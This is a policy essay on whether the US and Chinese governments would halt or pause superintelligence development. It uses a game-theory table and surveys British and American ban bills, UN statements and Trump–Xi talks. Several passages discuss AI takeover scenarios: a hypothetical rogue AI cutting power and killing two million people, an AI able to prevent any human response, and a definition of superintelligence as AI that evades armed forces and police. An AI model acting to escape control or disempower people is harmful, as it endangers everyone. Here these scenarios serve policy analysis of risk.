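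Pacing avoids many of the drawbacks of a ban. Researchers would continue to study new models, unused computing power would not build up for decades, and people would get new medicines sooner than under a ban. Governments could also require companies to slow down without restricting what scientists may publish or preparing to bomb data centers.

Someone who thinks the danger is moderate may therefore find a ban excessive. Scher and colleagues quote Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization. If that catastrophe meant extinction, and the risk fell by 10% a year, the best delay in Bostrom's basic model would be between zero and just under three years. At MIRI's level of pessimism, it would be about 16 years, or more than twice that if safety research made very slow progress. Caring about future generations would lengthen these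 delays.

But companies may be unable to slow down even that much on their own. A leading developer can take extra precautions only until a competitor catches up, and Bostrom puts the current lead at a few months. To get more time, companies would have to trust one another, or governments would have to enforce rules on them. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, he thinks the two governments might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centers were idle. This suspension would require some of the same inspections as a halt, but the governments could agree from the start when to resume.

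## Whether governments would agree to a halt

Even a short suspension of large training runs would need the consent of the American and Chinese governments. The case for a pivotal act depended on the claim that governments would never agree to stop AI development. Yudkowsky offered little evidence for that in 2021, and by 2023 he had weakened "never" to "probably not". By late 2026 there was much more evidence. Legislators in Britain and the United States had introduced bills to ban superintelligence, and the American and Chinese presidents had held three summits in a year, but neither the United States nor China had adopted a halt.

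### A race or a problem of trust

Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to build a superintelligence or halt development. The scores here are invented. Losing the race but surviving is worth 0, and winning it is worth 10. If both countries build, neither clearly wins and each gets 3. If both halt, each avoids the cost of racing and gets 5. Extinction is worth −100, and for now assume it is as likely if one country builds as if both do.

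| What happens | A country's score if neither believes in the risk | Its expected score if both put the risk at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 5 | 5 |
| It builds and its rival halts | 10 | −45 |
| Both build | 3 | −48.5 |
| It halts and its rival builds | 0 | −50 |

If neither government believes in the risk, each does better by building, whatever the other does. Both therefore build and get a payoff of 3, although both would have got 5 if they had halted. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a promise to halt is worth little unless somebody can detect and punish cheating.

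At a 50% risk, neither country wants to build if the other halts, because building would turn a score of 5 into −45. But if the rival builds anyway, building is slightly better than halting, because the danger exists either way and the builder might win. Each government therefore wants to halt as long as it expects the other to. Game theorists call this an assurance game. With these scores, the race turns into an assurance game once both governments put the risk above about 4.5%.

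The more worried a government is, the less assurance it needs that its rival will also halt. A government that puts the risk at 50% should halt if there is a 3% chance that its rival will too. At a 10% risk it needs to be 31% confident, and at 5% it needs to be 85% confident. Good verification therefore matters most to governments that are only moderately worried. Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, according to Common Dreams. At 20%, the required confidence is about 12%.

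A very worried government may not need assurance that its rival will also halt. If one project carries a 50% risk and two racing projects carry 52%, halting is better even if the rival builds. But if only one government believes in the danger, the other will build regardless. The worried government can then save itself only by persuading its rival or deterring it from building, which is why MIRI's draft agreement includes sanctions and military force.

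Miotti, who supports a ban, argued in Persuasion that no country has an interest in anyone building a technology that could overpower every government, including its own. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, made the same argument and concluded that all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition (Browne 2026). Both assume that governments will come to share their view of the danger.

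Some heads of AI companies also talk as if they were in an assurance game. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office about a different bill, notes that Demis Hassabis would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. Dario Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. Both men risked little by saying this, since each could be confident that the condition wouldn't be met soon.

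Opponents of a halt see a prisoner's dilemma. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* recommended talking to China but signing nothing binding, because a competitor might not reciprocate. An article from the National Institute for Public Policy went further, claiming that China favors AI arms control because it intends to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules.

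Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials, for their part, naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China, according to a column in Jewish World Review. Even if both governments fear superintelligence, they could fail to reach an agreement if each thinks the other wants one only to gain an advantage.

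### Proposals for a ban

People with very different politics signed the late-2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Miotti lists former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and former Joint Chiefs chairman Mike Mullen among the signatories. The ban they called for would have no fixed end date, which makes it a halt rather than a pause. But the statement did not commit any government to act, and none of these three was in office.

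The British bill is more detailed. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced it on 8 September 2026, and Miotti's organization, ControlAI, drafted it. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI that could seriously damage British security because it can overcome or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

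ControlAI's draft law would make it a crime to develop superintelligence intentionally or recklessly, punishable by up to life in prison. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The draft would also ban projects to automate AI research, and would require developers to take precautions against improving an AI's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology. It has no exemption for the British government.

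The draft would halt superintelligence development in Britain, but it wouldn't bind anyone elsewhere. One of its stated purposes is to secure progress toward an international prohibition. Sobel also wants Britain to put AI safety on the agenda when it chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027.

The bill is unlikely to become law. Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely pass because Parliament gives them little time, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. On the day Sobel introduced the bill, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government had declined to support it but was considering narrower measures on national security.

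The number of supporters in Parliament also depends on what members have endorsed. Sobel counts more than 125 parliamentarians who recognize superintelligence as a security threat and want binding rules on the most powerful AI, which could mean much less than a ban. Miotti counts more than 70 who asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt the bill itself. They did so within three days of a public warning by Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had resigned from Anthropic.

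In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed combining a permanent ban with a temporary pause. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first half of that definition would cover much of what people usually call AGI, so the permanent ban could begin well before AI far surpassed the best humans.

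The pause would apply to AI trained with at least 10^25 operations, ten times the ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), developers couldn't train, modify or fine-tune these systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. The department's head could adjust the threshold every year. Individuals who recklessly broke some of the rules could face up to 20 years in prison. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that the government could dissolve a company that did so.

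The American bill wouldn't bind other countries either, though it would direct the government to seek international agreements and use tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence abroad. Casar said in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) that some people in the technology industry opposed a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement. In the table, that objection makes sense for someone who doubts the danger, but even a pause by one country can be worthwhile for someone who fears extinction and thinks a race makes it more likely.

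Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. But the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Both versions went to committee in September.

Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original sponsors, then called for the new Congress to act on a pause, regulation and a ban on its first day. Bills that haven't passed lapse when a Congress ends in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. They would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto, and many Democrats have never endorsed a ban.

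The elections are weaker evidence of what voters want. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that about 45 local ballot measures concerned data centers, and that voters passed about 33 that restricted them. Most of the campaigns were about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Voters who reject a data center in their town haven't voted to stop somebody from building it elsewhere, though they might support a national ban for other reasons.

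In September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared at the United Nations that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "responsible pacing", according to Aguirre (2026) in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wanted every country to license AI companies and stop work on the most dangerous abilities, especially AI that improves itself.

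| Proposal | What it asks for | Whom it would bind |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement, October 2025 | A halt until experts and the public are satisfied | Nobody |
| Sobel's bill, September 2026 | A halt, with an international ban as a goal | People and companies under British law |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, September 2026 | A halt on superintelligence and a pause on other advanced AI | People and companies under American law |
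| Declaration by 22 countries, September 2026 | Human control of AI, with no halt or pause | Nobody |
| Guterres's speech, September 2026 | Pacing | Nobody |

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

President Trump has rejected limits on AI development several times. His Executive Order 14409 ruled out mandatory licensing of new models before release. In the same week that Guterres spoke, Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that the United States was far ahead of China and would stay there. Yudkowsky had feared in 2021 that officials would react this way.

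The administration has preferred voluntary commitments. Landes cites the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which companies made promises about power supply, infrastructure costs and investment in local communities, but accepted no binding safety rules for their most advanced models. An executive order set up reviews of new models before release, but Miotti notes in Persuasion that these are voluntary too.

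The government can quickly take an AI out of use when it sees a threat to national security. According to the same article, it used export controls to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, which forced the company to disable both. But officials wanted to keep the models from foreigners, and they could still help an American company build a stronger one without contradicting that aim.

The US government's attitude to talks with China changed in 2026. At a 2024 meeting in Geneva, Chinese officials had dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI policy center in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that almost no American policymakers supported formal discussions with China on governing AI. But by then Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed both governments, and officials were quietly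 exploring an emergency channel.

In September the U.S. and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred word for AI in general rather than referring specifically to the technology MIRI wants to ban. The Chinese government's version of the announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), has "AI" in the same places. Both versions describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits.

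The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent said that when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they also agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without reaching a definition.

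The two governments have completed parts of the first two stages of MIRI's six-stage path to a halt. They have an incident channel and have promised to compare testing methods, but they haven't announced any limits on training or plans to inspect each other's data centers. Supporters hadn't expected much more. The Center for American Progress urged the governments to discuss loss of control but warned against expecting a treaty from the September talks.

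On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump also said that the United States opposed any global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His government tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips the same day. A halt would require both countries to cooperate in tracking those chips, but for now each controls them to gain an advantage over the other.

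Xi sounds more receptive. China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said Xi told Trump they should work together to keep AI under human control. But a government can say this while expecting its own companies to keep AI under control, and Xi has not proposed a ban.

Seth Center, who led the American delegation in 2024, said in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that more Chinese researchers now take the danger seriously and that China's leaders discuss it more openly. But he thought Beijing might treat American fears as an opportunity to sell its own models around the world while American companies slowed down. A fourth Trump–Xi summit was due in December at the G20 meeting in Miami.

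### Waiting for a disaster

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who founded Gladstone AI, interviewed leading arms control negotiators and concluded that the United States and China won't sign an AI treaty if things continue as they are. Jeremie Harris doesn't oppose a treaty on principle. NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* describes him as a China hawk, but quotes him in July 2026 as saying a treaty might have to be "on the table". But in his interview with Shapira, he called a treaty a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it.

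In the United States, ratifying a treaty takes the approval of two thirds of the senators voting, so a treaty to halt AI would need many votes from both parties. Presidents often avoid the Senate vote by making agreements that aren't formally treaties. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was one, and Trump left it in 2018 without asking the Senate. A president could agree to halt AI the same way, but the next president could cancel the agreement just as easily, and MIRI wants a halt that might have to last for decades.

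The Harrises expect a direct deal between the leaders after a disaster. In Jeremie's example, a rogue AI leaves 93 million people without electricity for a month and two million die. Trump then meets Xi and insists that China stop. In the table, the disaster would move both governments from the first column to the second.

Nuclear arms control is a precedent for governments reaching agreements after a crisis. According to an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, American and Soviet nuclear negotiations achieved nothing substantial until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Within a year, the two countries had set up their hotline and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The article's claim is slightly exaggerated, because both countries had already suspended nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961 and joined a treaty that banned them in Antarctica. But the suspension collapsed, while the agreements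 made after the crisis lasted.

The missile crisis frightened both governments at once, but an AI disaster in one country might not frighten both, particularly if the other country blamed its rival's carelessness or suspected an attack. A disaster could also lead a frightened government to take over its AI companies and speed up development. The agreements of 1963 left both sides with their nuclear weapons, while a halt would require governments to give up a project they might still hope to finish first.

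People who want governments to act now think it is reckless to rely on a disaster to prompt a halt. A survivable disaster might never come, since an AI capable of killing millions might already be capable of preventing a response. If each year carried a 10% chance of a disaster frightening enough to produce negotiations and a 5% chance of an AI takeover, the disaster would come first about two thirds of the time. If half of such disasters led to a lasting halt, waiting would succeed about one time in three, and many people would still die in the disaster.

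Smaller incidents have already had some effect. The attack on Hugging Face in July killed nobody, but it helped bring about the American bill and the warnings at the UN. It did not persuade Trump to accept limits. Sobel called the present moment an "early warning shot" and doubted there would be many more. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety company, told Common Dreams that China is worried too, and that giving up on international policy too soon is "a loser attitude".

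The Harrises want the United States to prepare ways of enforcing an agreement in advance rather than wait until people die, since the verification tools aren't ready. But their forecast could discourage the politicians who would have to fund that preparation, if they hear only that a treaty is impossible.
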